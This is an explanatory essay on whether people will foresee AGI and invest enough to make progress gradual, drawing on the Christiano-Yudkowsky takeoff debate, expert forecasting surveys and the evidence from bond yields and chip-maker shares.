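# Will people see AGI coming and invest enough to make progress smooth?

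## The prediction that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do about all the cognitive work people can do. There is no agreed test for it. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has special significance, and it mentions that some commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, were ready to call OpenAI's model o3 AGI. The exact boundary matters less here because the prediction is as much about the systems that come before AGI as about AGI itself.

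Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how long it would last. Scott Alexander recounts their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to change the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades, each building on the last. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He thought that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would quickly make it far more capable than humans.

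A discontinuity is a sudden gain in capability much larger than the earlier trend would predict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If the best chess rating had been rising by 50 points a year and a new program added 500 at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on the metric. Alexander asks readers to imagine an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though IQ tripled in both years. The AI Impacts researchers found no persuasive argument that a large discontinuity is more likely around AGI than around other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but they regard the question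 as open.

### Christiano's essay and its test

After Hanson, Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side of the debate. He was a computer scientist working on AI safety at OpenAI when he published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. The essay uses "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow takeoff" for an acceleration spread across the wider economy.

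Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as AGI itself. If both are true, AGI will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed. Christiano considered this probable, but according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

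Christiano made the claim checkable by tying it to world output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output has never yet doubled in four years.

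In that definition, the four-year interval must be "complete" before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any fast takeoff would also count as slow, because an economy that doubles in a single year will normally also have doubled over the four years that contain it. Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 40 percent in successive years. It has then multiplied by 2.2, and if it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff was slow. If output instead grows by 3 percent in each of those four years, it rises by less than 13 percent, and a doubling in the fifth year would make the takeoff fast.

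Many readers have been misled by the word "slow." Christiano says slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. The difference is clearest in the years just before AI far beyond human ability arrives, assuming it arrives on the same date either way. If takeoff is fast, those years look much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano describes economic growth jumping from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent. If takeoff is slow, there is such a period, and AI is already transforming industries and armies before the most powerful systems arrive.

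Such a takeoff also wouldn't feel slow to anyone living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

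### The side-effect objection

Christiano spends much of the rest of the essay answering reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. One is that AGI might appear as a side effect of other work. Researchers might spend years improving AI at particular tasks, such as translating text or recognising images, without aiming at general ability. General ability could then emerge anyway, and there would be no reason for it to emerge gradually.

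Christiano accepts that abilities can change very fast, because he thinks they did in evolution. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for their capacity to do science or develop technology. A few changes to an ape not very different from a chimpanzee were enough to produce a species vastly better at both. His general rule is that progress tends to be continuous on whatever somebody is optimising, but features nobody is optimising can change very fast.

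He sums up his answer to the objection: "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily." If general ability is valuable and people can tell that it is within reach, they will pay for it, and designers will pursue it directly. Elsewhere in the essay, he says designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it. Since people will be optimising for general ability, a weak and expensive version should appear before anyone has a strong one.

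This prediction is about how people will behave, and nothing in the technology guarantees it. In this part of the argument, only this prediction distinguishes the case of AI from that of chimpanzees. If people failed to see AGI coming, general ability would remain neglected and the objection would still hold.

### The exchange of September 2021

Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* three years later. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he expects the first very powerful AI to kill everyone. On 14 September 2021, at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he commented on the essay section by section in a chat channel. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two argued for about two hours. MIRI (2021) posted the transcript on 22 November.

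They barely disagreed about the side-effect objection. Yudkowsky wrote that he "never expected AGI to be a side-effect", except in the sense that a lot of supporting technology comes from work with other aims. He thought AGI would be easier to build on purpose than by accident, and that an explicit AGI project would build it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect somebody to build AGI deliberately, but they disagree about what comes before it and how much money will be invested by then. Yudkowsky pictures a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, because the gap between a prototype and a commercial product is wide. In his view, earlier versions need not have earned much or changed much. Christiano told him that earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same things as the decisive one. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system built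 years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. He also expected investment in the industry to have reached trillions of dollars by the time the decisive system was built.

Yudkowsky also objected to the claim that slow takeoff means more impact sooner. He pointed out that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI to come at a later date than he does. The effects come earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the date of that arrival is also disputed. He seems to be right, because Christiano's statement compares two worlds where superintelligence arrives on the same date, which gives no reason to expect large effects by any particular year.

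The output test was no better suited to Yudkowsky's view, under which nobody would survive to score it. He expected world output to grow about 5 percent a year right up until AI killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep useful AI out of most of the economy. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

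This made it hard for them to find anything to bet on. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano expects everything to grow steadily, Yudkowsky expects the same until we suddenly die, and the two worlds look identical until then. Three months later, they did agree to bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, though Alexander had trouble seeing how this related to takeoff. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's doubling test a 69 percent chance of coming out as he expected, down about 4 percent after the debate. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

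### Three links

Christiano's sentence about seeing AGI coming contains two claims, and it answers the objection only with the help of a third:

- **Recognition:** people realise that AGI is coming while it is still some way off.
- **Money:** that realisation brings in heavy investment early enough to matter.
- **Smoothing:** the investment makes progress more gradual, so that no small group can leap far ahead of everyone else.

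In MIRI's transcript, Christiano said his view implies that it is easier to make large improvements to things on which people have spent little. He called it "a separate prediction" that people would spend heavily on all the relevant technologies, until the supply of skilled workers became the main limit.

People would have failed to see AGI coming if the decisive system arrived while most investors, officials and researchers still thought AGI was decades away. Alexander describes a fast takeoff this way, with conventional wisdom still putting transformative AI (AI that matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) thirty years off. People could also recognise that AI is important but be wrong about which line of research leads to AGI. Yudkowsky described himself to Christiano as the more pessimistic of the two about other people's ability to notice the obvious. But not everyone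 needs to see AGI coming. A few laboratories and their backers may suffice if they have enough money, so public scepticism is only weak evidence against the prediction.

Even if people saw AGI coming in time, they might not invest heavily. Yudkowsky's reason for doubt in 2021 was that investment follows profit, and regulators would keep AI from being profitable in much of the economy. The timing of the spending also matters. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose about tenfold in a single year, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Companies might also invest heavily in AI to sell advertising or office software, without thinking about AGI. The field would still be crowded and progress might well be smooth, but not because people had foreseen AGI.

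A large discontinuity in something people cared about and were already spending heavily to improve would be evidence against smoothing. A jump in a neglected area would not count, because Christiano's argument predicts jumps there. Yudkowsky worried about a case between these two, in which a trillion dollars goes into what looks like AI research but the decisive system is a strange prototype outside the main line of that work. Progress could also jump, however much money was in the field, if the technology has a threshold past which a slightly better system can suddenly do vastly more.

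Each link depends on the one before, so modest doubts add up. If recognition has an 80 percent chance, investment has an 80 percent chance given recognition, and smoothing has an 80 percent chance given both, the whole chain has about a 51 percent chance. A broken chain would not by itself make a fast takeoff likely. Christiano's premise that worse versions come first does not require heavy investment, and if AI Impacts is right about how rare large discontinuities are, progress could be smooth whether or not people see AGI coming.

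Christiano wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff would leave some time to experiment with approaches to safety, and time for policymakers to understand and respond. But he expected the whole process to last only a few years, and he did not claim that people would be well prepared. He warned that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

Christiano did not claim that the money would go to safety either. "Invest heavily" means investing in more capable AI, and a company that sees AGI coming has a commercial motive to build it, however much it spends on keeping it under control. In 2021 he also allowed that a group could still pull ahead of rivals who were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, though he thought it would be hard. Smoother progress may not be safer. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially the more frightening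 of the two, because the strategic situation would keep changing before anyone could carry out a careful plan.

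## Whether researchers and forecasters recognise AGI early

In 2017, the year before Christiano predicted that people would see AGI coming, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that most of them would not. He begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time.

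Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others look calm too. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so people can leave without losing face. He thinks an alarm has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

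Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no such alarm. People can dispute any sign of progress, as they did when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some had expected this to require something close to general intelligence, and they mostly learned that chess is easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected researchers to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 "until very near the end", with no moment when everyone agrees that it is respectable to call AGI imminent.

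The essay claims that hardly anyone can tell how close AGI is, and that no event will convince everyone. Only the first claim counts directly against Christiano's prediction, because an investor who privately believes that AGI is near can buy chips without waiting for others to agree, and does better by buying before they do.

### Flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky's evidence on whether researchers will recognise AGI early comes mainly from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting net energy from splitting atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work did worse. Four years after the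 Wrights flew, some eminent intellectuals still said heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

His explanation is that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people are ready for it, while everyone else judges how far away it is by how hard the problem looks with the tools they have. When people can't see how to do something, it feels the same to them whether it is two years away or fifty. He thought AI researchers were in this position. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which AI was then scoring 50 to 60 percent. Within months, an AI system scored about 70 percent on that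 test.

These cases support less than Yudkowsky concludes from them, because he picked them for ending in surprise. We would also have to count the breakthroughs experts predicted correctly, and the ones they promised that never came, to know how often they miss a breakthrough that is close. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that people also said "fifty years" when the true answer was fifty years.

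Wright's and Fermi's doubts are even weaker evidence about investment, since neither man's doubts stopped him from building his aircraft or reactor. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, but by then the American government had spent years and a fortune on the Manhattan Project. A technology can therefore surprise the public even when its funders saw it coming. This only partly supports Christiano's view, because the Manhattan Project was also a single group far ahead of everyone else, which he expects not to happen with AGI. For him to be right, several rival funders would have to see AGI coming.

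A commenter under the essay pointed out that even a perfect forecaster might give no warning. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need another twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on one unpredictable insight, good forecasts will likewise keep predicting the same wait until it arrives, and Wright's and Fermi's errors may not have been errors of reasoning. But if AGI comes from many measurable improvements adding up, the predicted wait should shrink as it approaches.

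AI progress since about 2020 looks more like an accumulation of advances. By then, researchers had published papers on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance regularly improves with the computing power used to train it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) that GPT-4 did not surprise people who were following this research. The Wrights and Fermi had no comparable curve to extrapolate, although a curve of test performance does not show which point on it is AGI.

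### Concern without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, wrote the most detailed reply. She strongly agreed with about half of the essay and tentatively accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious. She disagreed about how much the missing alarm matters, because she doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stays put even though a fire alarm is also ringing. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, or signalling that some authority wants the building empty.

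In her account, groups usually respond to danger by gradually escalating. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows or fades with each exchange. She thinks societies do the same. A small group of people was already worried about ozone depletion and investigating it before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory. Bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Concern about recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms) also started with a few people and grew, leading to the Asilomar conference, though some scientists remained opposed until the end.

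Grace selected her cases too, and they concern whether a danger is real, not when a technology will arrive. Ozone loss also gives people years to settle an argument, which a fast takeoff might not. She admits that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Events since 2017 fit her account better than Yudkowsky's. He predicted that when only the last piece of AGI was missing, heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about it. According to 80,000 Hours, by January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI was saying that his company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had shortened his forecast from "as soon as 10 years" to three to five years within months. In June 2026 Hassabis said AGI was only a few years away. Even Yann LeCun, long a prominent critic of language models, now expects it in "several years". Altman and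 Hassabis have AI to sell, so their statements are weak evidence that AGI is near, but much better evidence that respectable people can say it is.

Yudkowsky's claim about agreement has held so far. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but 80,000 Hours still reports that many experts think AGI will arrive well after 2030.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The best record of AI researchers' opinions is a series of surveys that AI Impacts began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. All three surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey also went to researchers who had recently published in a leading journal.

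Grace and colleagues' main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they call high-level machine intelligence. They told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This definition is stricter than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. They asked a different, randomly chosen group when all occupations would be fully automatable.

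| Round | Respondents | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 10 or 50 percent. People often call the dates medians, but they are not the answers of a median researcher. The average hides a great deal of disagreement among respondents.

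The 50 percent date for every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas with the die the distance would have stayed the same.

But researchers in the later rounds expected 15 of 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Forecasts close to 2047 also predate these surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050. They asked different people and used an easier definition, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Still, a date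 in the 2040s should not be read as proof that researchers have noticed AGI coming, because experts were giving such dates before modern language models existed.

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that such surveys may attract optimists about the field. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias and found little sign of it. They described the survey vaguely in their invitations and paid respondents $50. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive. That low share eases the concern about who responded, but it also means that most of the survey's dates come from people who had not considered the question in depth.

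### How the wording changes the answer

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet the question about occupations produced a later date than the question about tasks, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Yudkowsky took the 2016 gap as a sign that researchers had no model of future progress behind their answers and were saying what sounded respectable. A commenter under his essay suggested a less damning explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. They may then have given a later date for all occupations to stay consistent with those answers. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. They add that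 only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

A subtler change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the probability of it by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 or 40 years ahead. In 2023 the first group put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

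So no single date from these surveys deserves much trust, though changes between surveys that used the same wording deserve more. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. More researchers answered in 2023, but adding them did not noticeably change the mix of opinions.

### Forecasts that have come due

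It is too early to check a forecast for 2047, but some narrower forecasts have already proved wrong. Respondents in 2023 estimated when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The date by which they gave this a 50 percent chance was later than 2047. 80,000 Hours reports that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by October 2026, more than twenty years early.

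In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of AI experts who answer repeated surveys. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for the 2023 survey of researchers. Their forecasts were still far too low for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, so later sets could be harder, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

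People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people, most of whom the website AI Digest recruited through social media and its newsletter. The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the result. The starting scores for SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3 results, which appeared around the time of the survey.

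| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
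| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were almost exact. Forecasters underestimated progress in hacking and computer use, and overestimated it in software repairs. They did worse on AI's effects in the wider world. They expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem as actually did, and only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that the usual reasoning would have produced much too low a forecast even with the correct figure, because revenue grew almost fivefold in the year.

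These forecasters were not typical people, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later predicted the 2025 results about as well as the others. We therefore can't learn much about who is right about AGI from who correctly predicts next year's test scores, because people who agree on the scores can disagree about what they mean.

Over longer periods, even enthusiasts have underestimated AI progress. The 80,000 Hours article's author forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI had saturated the test by September 2026. LeCun, a sceptic, made the same mistake. In 2022 he said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer that question with some consistency.

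Most of these misses were forecasts that put progress too late, as we would expect if people judge future progress by present difficulty, as Yudkowsky argues. But he also believed that opinion would hardly move, and forecasters have kept revising their estimates. 80,000 Hours finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates dramatically over the last few years.

### Insiders, the field and the public

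How much warning all this provides depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. Suppose for illustration that it arrives in 2030.

A few insiders recognised early that more computing power would keep producing more capable models, and papers on scaling laws had set out this view by 2020. If AGI arrives in 2030, that would be ten years' warning of a kind, although expecting models to improve is not the same as expecting AGI by a given date. By January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all saying publicly that AGI or something like it was probably a few years away, which would be five years' warning. Insiders also see unreleased models before anyone else, so they should be the first to notice if progress speeds up.

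There is no single date when most of the field recognised that AGI was coming. Researchers have long given early AGI some chance, and in 2016 their averaged forecast put 10 percent on machines being able to do every task by 2025. If recognition means thinking AGI is more likely than not within about fifteen years, the field as a whole had not yet done so in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had moved towards that view by 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert then expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, meaning a large effect but a smaller one than the Industrial Revolution's.

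The panel also compared several scenarios for 2030, and the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say the "rapid" one had come closest to what happened. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent probability but changed the text after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If AGI did arrive in 2030, most of the field would have had little or no warning that it was likely, despite years of warning that it was possible.

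Governments began to hear experts' warnings about AI in 2023. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the Center for AI Safety published a statement in late May on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many leading AI experts. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the experts' warnings and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. But in 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big technology companies were pursuing it in earnest.

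The 2025 forecasting survey measures the American public's recognition of AGI only indirectly. At the end of that year, five years before AGI's supposed arrival, well under 1 percent of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. This figure reflects priorities and can't show when the public recognised AGI, because someone can expect AGI, or worry about it, and still care more about the cost of living.

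Christiano's prediction may only require a few well-funded laboratories to see AGI coming, and by early 2025 three rival laboratories were openly saying that they did. They could not fund its development themselves, however, and market prices offer some evidence of whether investors believed them.

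## What bond and share prices say about investors' expectations

Governments borrow by selling bonds, and a bond's yield is the yearly return its buyer gets. The real interest rate is that yield minus expected inflation. Yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, show it almost directly. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real rates reveal how soon investors expect transformative AI. They argue that if investors thought it likely within a few decades, long-term real rates would be much higher than they were in 2023.

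### Why expecting transformative AI should raise rates

The argument is that interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People save to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter less to her then than it does now. Someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save. In both cases, people lend less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

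Economists summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is:

r = ρ + σg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), g is the growth rate, σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues, who first made their case in a forum post in January 2023, set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. With ordinary growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3 percent. With growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI, it is 31 percent. With ordinary growth and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 8 percent.

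These examples assume that everyone knows what is coming. Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone, and otherwise growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent. If transformative AI has no chance of arriving, the 30-year real interest rate in the model is 2.8 percent. The table shows how much different forecasts from the end of 2022 add to that rate.

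| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The additions are smaller than the 31 percent example suggests. In the model, a bond that pays out after the transformation is worth very little to its owner, who by then is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Buyers therefore value the bond almost entirely for the chance that it pays out before any transformation, and a small chance of transformation lowers its price only slightly. Whether AI turns out well or badly also makes little difference. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0 to 100 percent, the interest rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

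### The low rates of 2022 and two readings of them

At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year real rates in the United States were both 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. No real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI arriving within ten years.

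They also checked whether real interest rates have predicted growth in the past. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. For the 2023 paper, they also estimated real rates from ordinary bonds, using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found much the same. But all these economies grew by ordinary amounts, and because growth and rates both change slowly, many of the data points are not independent.

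Evidence on extinction risk is harder to get because nobody has measured how that risk has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

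One reading of the low rates is that investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues this way, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. A one-year rate is poor evidence for that claim because it mostly reflects expectations about the coming year, but the 30-year rate the paper also cites was only 1.6 percent.

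Or investors may be wrong. Bond prices fall when rates rise, so anyone who expects AGI soon could profit by betting against long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues estimate that if rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. They mention that Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

Which reading is correct matters a great deal for forecasting AGI, but less for whether people see it coming, because on both readings most investors in 2022 did not expect transformative AI soon. We would be wrong to infer this from the low rates only if investors did expect it and their expectations did not raise rates.

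### Whether informed investors would move rates

That could happen if a correct bet does not pay. Imagine a contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If money is worthless by then, nobody wants to hold the contract on the last day, so nobody will pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. A bet on rising rates has the same problem unless rates rise while money is still useful. For that to happen, other savers must notice some years in advance that AGI is coming.

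This problem is more serious in a fast takeoff, where rates may never rise in time for the trader to profit, as Chow and colleagues accept. A slow takeoff would give other savers time to notice. Chow and colleagues add that people can act on their belief without waiting for anyone else, by borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now.

However, a few people spending more and saving less would barely move world interest rates. If ten million people each spent an extra $10,000 a year, world saving would fall by $100 billion, out of well over $20 trillion. A large fund can bet far more than its owners could spend, so a few big traders might be enough to move rates. Commenters under the post disagreed about whether such traders exist. One thought that traders had not considered the probability of transformative AI. Another said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would stake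 the firm's money on a bet about interest rates that might take years to pay off. Others found it hard to believe that people with such a strong incentive to think about AI had missed so much public discussion of it.

If the sceptical commenters are right, long-term rates mostly reflect what pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers expect. Rates would then be a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive, but still a reasonable guide to how widely investors expect it.

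Fear of extinction may also not lead people to spend more. They might plan for the case in which they survive, just as a losing card player should play as if the cards she needs will turn up, because her choices make no difference otherwise. But the card player gains nothing by giving up, whereas people who save less get to enjoy the money now. Chow and colleagues cite a few studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, though they consider this evidence severely limited. By contrast, people may save more to prepare for a disaster they expect to survive, which pushes interest rates down.

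### When AI enriches only some people

People who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich others have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors affect bond prices more than poor ones do, and that growth of 30 percent a year would not be possible without benefits across the economy.

The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which AGI speeds up growth but lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Rates fall because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who buy safe bonds may gain little, or lose wages, so they keep saving. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save to secure a share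 of AI's output, and rates instead rise well before it arrives.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth might bring goods that nobody can buy today, such as twenty more years of healthy life, and people might save to afford them.

Low interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors do not expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect AI to enrich its owners.

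### Whether chip-makers' shares are a better guide

Investors who expect AGI soon can buy shares in companies that make AI chips, which is simpler than betting on interest rates. They don't have to wait for everyone else to expect AGI, because demand for chips rises as AI models improve. An investor could make a lot of money this way and have time to spend it, even if AGI later made money worthless.

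Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to investors' expectations. Fear of extinction should lower share prices and hope of growth might raise them, so the two could cancel out. Even hope on its own has an unclear effect, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, and at higher rates investors pay less today for later profits.

Yet one of Chow and colleagues' own examples of a well-informed market involves shares. They report that after the American government announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bombs used lithium. Investors with specific knowledge had apparently bought shares in suppliers of the scarce ingredient. The equivalent supplier in AI would be a chip-maker.

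Chip-makers' share prices are probably a better guide than long-term bond yields to whether informed people expect AI to need a lot of computing power. But share prices don't show what investors think the chips are for, since a company might buy the same ones for an AGI project or an office assistant. Long-term bond yields should move much only if investors expect very large changes in the economy, but a well-informed minority may be too small to move them at all.

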